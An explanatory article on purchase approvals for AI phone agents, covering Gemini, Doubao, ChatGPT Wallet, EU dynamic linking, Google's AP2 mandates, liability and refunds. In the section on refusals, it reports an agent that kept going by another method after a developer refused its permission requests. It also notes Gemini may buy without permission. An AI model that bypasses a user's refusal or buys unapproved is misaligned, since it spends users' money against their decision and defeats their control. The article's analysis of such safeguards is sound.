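Warnings about fraud lose their effect in a similar way, but better buttons may help. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested versions of a mock banking app on people in the UK, 8,958 of whom completed all three tasks: paying for a kitchen renovation, a second-hand laptop and overdue taxes. One of the three was a fraud that the participant could recognise from clues, and participants earned rewards for avoiding it and making the other two payments.

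Warnings that stressed the possible loss or what other people do reduced the share of participants who fell for the fraud by 18%, but their effect was no longer statistically significant by the third payment. Another version of the app warned people only about risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank. Participants using that version were 81% less likely to fall for the fraud than those using the ordinary app, and 94% less likely when the fraudulent payment came third.

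These effects are large and, unlike the effects of the warnings, did not fade. But the figures cover only fraudulent payments, and a prominent "Cancel" button could also lead people to abandon legitimate ones. Abandoning a dinner order would matter less than abandoning payment of an overdue tax bill, provided the agent kept the cart so the user could finish later.

A payment screen could give "Change something" and "Not now" as much space as "Pay". "Change something" would let the user correct a detail such as the address without losing the rest of the order. "Not now" would help someone who has opened the screen in the middle of a conversation and would otherwise approve the payment just to dismiss the screen.

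Refusing also has to stop the purchase. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another method. The developer could not tell whether it was still within the limit. If a user refuses a $60 order, the agent should not buy the same meal through another app or with another card unless the user asks for it again.

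## How phone agents and payment systems handle the final step

A refusal is most likely to hold if the agent cannot pay without the user. Some phone agents on sale in late 2026 therefore stop at the checkout and hand the app back to the user. Other systems let the agent check out but make the user approve the payment in a separate wallet or banking app.

### Gemini on Pixel and Galaxy phones

Google's Gemini assistant can operate selected Android apps on the Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 series. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user describes the task and, if necessary, confirms a plan. Gemini then works in the background on a virtual phone, even if the user closes the chat. The user can tap "View progress" to watch live, and can stop the task or take control at any time.

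The user normally makes the final tap. Google has designed Gemini to hand control to the user to finalise transactions, enter passwords or payment details, sign in and create accounts. When ordering food, the user therefore sees the delivery app's own checkout page before paying. If the user never comes back, the dishes may stay in the cart.

Google is inconsistent about whether the user always takes the final step. On its product page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, it promises that users "always confirm" the final action. On its help page, it says only that Gemini "may" pause, and it lists buying something without permission among the possible mistakes. Google tells app developers that Gemini is designed to alert users before a purchase, but the agent could still make the final tap after an alert. The feature is also in beta, so the handover is best understood as intended behaviour rather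 than a guarantee.

Gemini also aims to ask for confirmation before it changes details such as a delivery address. This wouldn't help with the dinner order, because the app has already filled in the office address and the agent fails to change it. The user's best chance to notice the wrong address is on the checkout page.

Google describes monitoring as the most important protection, although the main attraction of background execution is that the user can do something else in the meantime. Google also advises against using the feature for tasks that involve sensitive information. In March 2026, 9to5Google listed six supported apps, all of which sell rides, food or drink: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks.

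### Doubao and the apps that refuse it

ByteDance's Doubao assistant has deeper access to the phone, but far more apps have blocked it. It first appeared in December 2025 on a preview phone, the nubia M153, where it could work in the background while the owner used other apps. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that WeChat soon began showing users warnings and logging them out, and that ByteDance restricted the assistant's use in finance, rewards and gaming.

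In its security whitepaper from that month, translated in Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), ByteDance promises a second confirmation before high-risk operations, including financial transactions and irreversible actions. This is a weaker commitment than handing control to the user, because the assistant could still make the final tap after the user confirms.

The consumer version followed in September 2026, with phone operation as a beta feature. In ByteDance's example, a user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms a commonly used address, selects a vehicle type and starts the order (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*).

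The Doubao phone has a dedicated AI key that reads the user's fingerprint. The user can then start a task without unlocking the phone separately, according to 券商中国's *“豆包手机”来了！有哪些不一样？*, a Chinese report on the launch. The fingerprint shows who started the task, but it can't show that they approved a purchase, because the agent hasn't put anything in the cart yet.

凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) describes SAEP, a ByteDance protocol that lets developers allow the Doubao phone assistant to operate their apps, refuse it, or forbid particular operations such as screenshots or simulated input. For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's apps and others whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance planned to extend it gradually to apps whose developers had not refused.

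闫 (2026) reports in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* that some owners of the preview phone who relied on the assistant to order food or hail a ride could no longer do so once the notice period began.

中新经纬's *豆包手机想替你管钱，多家银行说“不”* (2026) reports that by mid-October, 155 apps had refused access to the Doubao phone's AI agent, including 66 from Tencent, 23 from Alibaba and 11 from the food delivery company Meituan. The financial apps included Alipay and those of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Merchants Bank. The phone's owners can still use these apps but must make every tap themselves.

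A manager at one bank that refused told 中新经纬 that its main concerns were the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data and unclear responsibility for losses. The 虎嗅网 commentary *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026) notes that an industry standard forbids agents to read or operate a financial app's screen without the institution's authorisation. A ByteDance subsidiary helped to write the standard.

The same commentary contrasts Doubao with Apple, Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi and Google, which favour functions that apps define for AI systems to call. Google in fact uses both methods, since Gemini calls a connected app's functions when it can and otherwise operates the screen. A function named "place order" is easy to recognise as a purchase, but calling it may not show the user a checkout page.

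Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent can also ask for confirmation, but any product built on it would still need a rule about whether the user or the agent makes the final tap.

### One purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for Pro subscribers in the United States in November 2026. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to work with dots, its personal agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides the user's card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase.

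Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe the process. A purchase goes as follows:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which is necessary only once.
2. The user asks a dot to buy something, and the dot prepares the purchase.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
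4. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, and the system records what the user allowed the agent to buy.
5. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
6. The dot pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card.

Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card number, so a malicious page cannot trick the agent into revealing it. During the review, the user can also notice that the cart holds one curry instead of two. But if the approval screen showed only the items, total and card, the user would not see that the food was going to the office or that it would arrive tomorrow.

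It also matters how narrowly the token limits what the agent can buy. Visa describes its tokens as bound to specific agents and use cases, with authorisation in real time, but a "use case" could be much broader than one order at one shop. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in 2025, limits a token more specifically, to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time.

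A shop may reject an order even after the user approves it. OpenAI warns that websites may block its agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases. Pogorelec points out that shops that tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. Other companies block agents deliberately. Constantin reports that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to stop them from booking tickets. Someone who approves a dinner order and puts the phone away may therefore not learn until much later that the order failed.

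The wallet follows OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which was prone to errors and which few merchants adopted, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI retired it in March. The company expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, instead of approving each one with a fingerprint.

### Tying an approval to an amount and a payee

A screen can display one action while the software executes another, so an approval has to be tied to the transaction the payment system records.

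EU law has required a link of this kind since 2019. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a customer who makes an electronic payment normally has to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds a requirement called dynamic linking, which has four parts:

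- The payer must learn the amount and the payee.
- The authentication must produce a code specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must make the code invalid.

The regulation does not prescribe a particular calculation. One simple method is:

code = MAC(K, amount, payee, transaction number)

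MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that software calculates from a message and a secret key. K is the secret key, which only the bank and the customer's device hold, and the fingerprint lets the device use it. When the payment request arrives, the bank repeats the calculation with the amount and payee in that request. If the customer approved €60 and the request is for €66, the two codes differ and the bank rejects the payment. The transaction number stops anyone from using the same code for a second €60 order.

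This is strong protection against a changed price or a diverted payment, but it covers only the amount and the payee. A €60 order for the wrong dishes still produces a valid code, and so does an order from the wrong branch if the payee is the delivery company instead of the restaurant.

The rule also has exceptions, such as one that lets a bank skip the authentication for many online payments of up to €30. The United States, where ChatGPT Wallet operates, has no equivalent rule, so the link there depends on the checks that the wallet and the card networks choose to make.

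### Approving a purchase live or in advance

The EU rule suits purchases where the customer is present to approve a known amount. But an agent may also buy something while the user is asleep, such as a concert ticket that goes on sale at midnight. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates to distinguish the two cases.

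When the user is present, the shop signs the cart, committing to the items and the price. The user then reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key on their device. The signed cart also includes the destination, so it covers more of the order than the EU rule does. If anyone later changes a signed detail, the signature no longer matches.

When the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand. This describes what they want and can set a price limit, an expiry time and a list of acceptable shops or products. It can also require that the purchase be refundable. The agent can then buy anything that meets the conditions without asking again. The payment record shows whether the user was present, so the bank can consider this when it assesses the risk.

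For the dinner order, the differences would look roughly like this:

| What goes wrong | EU rule | Cart signed live | Limits signed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises by $6 after approval | The bank rejects the payment | The signature no longer matches | The payment goes through if it is under the limit |
| The cart holds one curry instead of two | No protection | The user can notice before signing | No protection unless the limits specify the quantity |
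| The food is going to the office | No protection | The user can notice before signing | No protection unless the limits specify the address |
| The agent places the order twice | The second payment needs a new approval | The second cart needs a new signature | Depends on whether the limits allow a second purchase |

A limit on each purchase and a limit on total spending protect against different errors. Suppose an agent can spend up to $60 per order, and a fault makes it order the same $60 dinner repeatedly. The limit on each order would not stop it, but a monthly limit of $240 would stop it after the fourth dinner.

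Spending limits cap the worst loss but don't make mistakes less likely. If 3% of $60 dinner orders contain an error that wastes the full price, an agent with advance permission loses an average of $1.80 per order. If the user checks each order first, catches half the errors and spends ten cents' worth of time doing so, the average cost falls to $1.00. The difference over 50 dinners is $40, which some people would pay to avoid 50 interruptions. Advance permission is much harder to justify for a nonrefundable flight.

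Advance permission suits purchases that the user can describe completely, such as a particular brand of coffee below a certain price. It is riskier when the user has requirements they haven't stated. For example, someone who authorises "dinner for two, under $60" may not think to exclude a restaurant's branch on the other side of town.

### What a fingerprint proves

A fingerprint or face scan shows that the right person was probably holding the phone when the system asked for approval, but not that they read the screen. Face ID can check that the user's eyes are directed at the phone, but it can't tell whether they read the address or looked only at the total. Since people often approve prompts out of habit, adding a fingerprint check to a confirmation screen may do little to help them notice a wrong order.

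A cart can have a valid signature and still be wrong. If the agent misunderstood the request, AP2 would still protect the incorrect order from tampering.

A record of what the user approved can help or hurt them in a dispute. If the user approved two curries and the agent bought a television, the record is good evidence that the user didn't authorize the purchase. But if the approval screen listed one curry instead of two and the user approved it without noticing, the record makes it harder to argue that the order was a mistake.

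### Who bears the loss

If an agent prepares the wrong order and the user approves it, the user will probably bear the loss. Under Google's terms, users are responsible for Gemini's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases.

Some legal scholars would reach a similar result. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University, whom 闫 quotes, argues that an agent only assists the user or acts for them, so the legal effects of its actions should belong to the user. Ge made this argument to show that agents should not also need each app's permission, and did not directly address wrong purchases, but the principle would make it difficult for a user to disown one.

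Card networks have procedures for disputed payments, but these may not fit an agent's mistakes. Global News reports that Visa's Jack Forestell expects to ask, as for any other transaction, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged that things might change if both are true but there is still a problem. The dinner order could be such a case, because the user intended to buy dinner and the restaurant delivered what the order requested, but the food went to an empty office.

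The user is in a stronger position if they did not approve the payment. In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment quickly, and the customer usually bears no more than €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank also cannot rely solely on its record that someone used the card or app, because this does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

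US federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. The cap applies only to use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A person who linked a card and told an agent to shop has given it some authority, so they may struggle to show that a bad purchase was unauthorised. Banks also face a risk, because customers may report an agent's mistakes as fraud. It is uncertain how courts will divide these losses among users, banks and the companies that make the agents.

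When a user pays through ChatGPT Wallet, the business is still responsible for delivery and returns, and the card's protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. If a restaurant sends the wrong dish, the user can complain as if they had placed the order themselves.

### What a refund changes

A refund makes a wrong purchase less costly but rarely fully undoes it. EU consumers can withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay to return the goods. The right does not cover food that spoils quickly, hotel rooms for particular dates or passenger transport, which are some of the purchases people most want phone agents to make.

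The rule for deciding whether a look is worthwhile used L for the loss that the user could not recover. A possible refund changes it to:

L = P − r × R + h

The expected loss from a mistaken order is L = P − rR + h, where P is the price, R is the refund available, r is the chance of getting it, and h is the cost of claiming it. Suppose a $60 order has an 80% chance of a full refund, and claiming it takes ten minutes, worth $7.50 at $45 an hour. L is then $60 − $48 + $7.50 = $19.50. With a 3% error rate and a user who notices half the errors, a check is worth about 29 cents, compared with 90 cents for an order with no refund.

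Even a guaranteed refund would not cover the $7.50 of effort. The check would then be worth about 11 cents, barely more than the ten cents it costs, so an agent could reasonably skip the question for a user who does not mind. But the formula includes only money and time. The refund may take days to arrive, and the user would still have no dinner at seven.

Free cancellation helps only if the user notices a mistake in time, so an agent that works in the background should report a purchase immediately, with the delivery address and the cancellation deadline. If the agent tells the user at 6:05 that dinner is on its way to the office and that cancellation is free until 6:15, the user has ten minutes to cancel.
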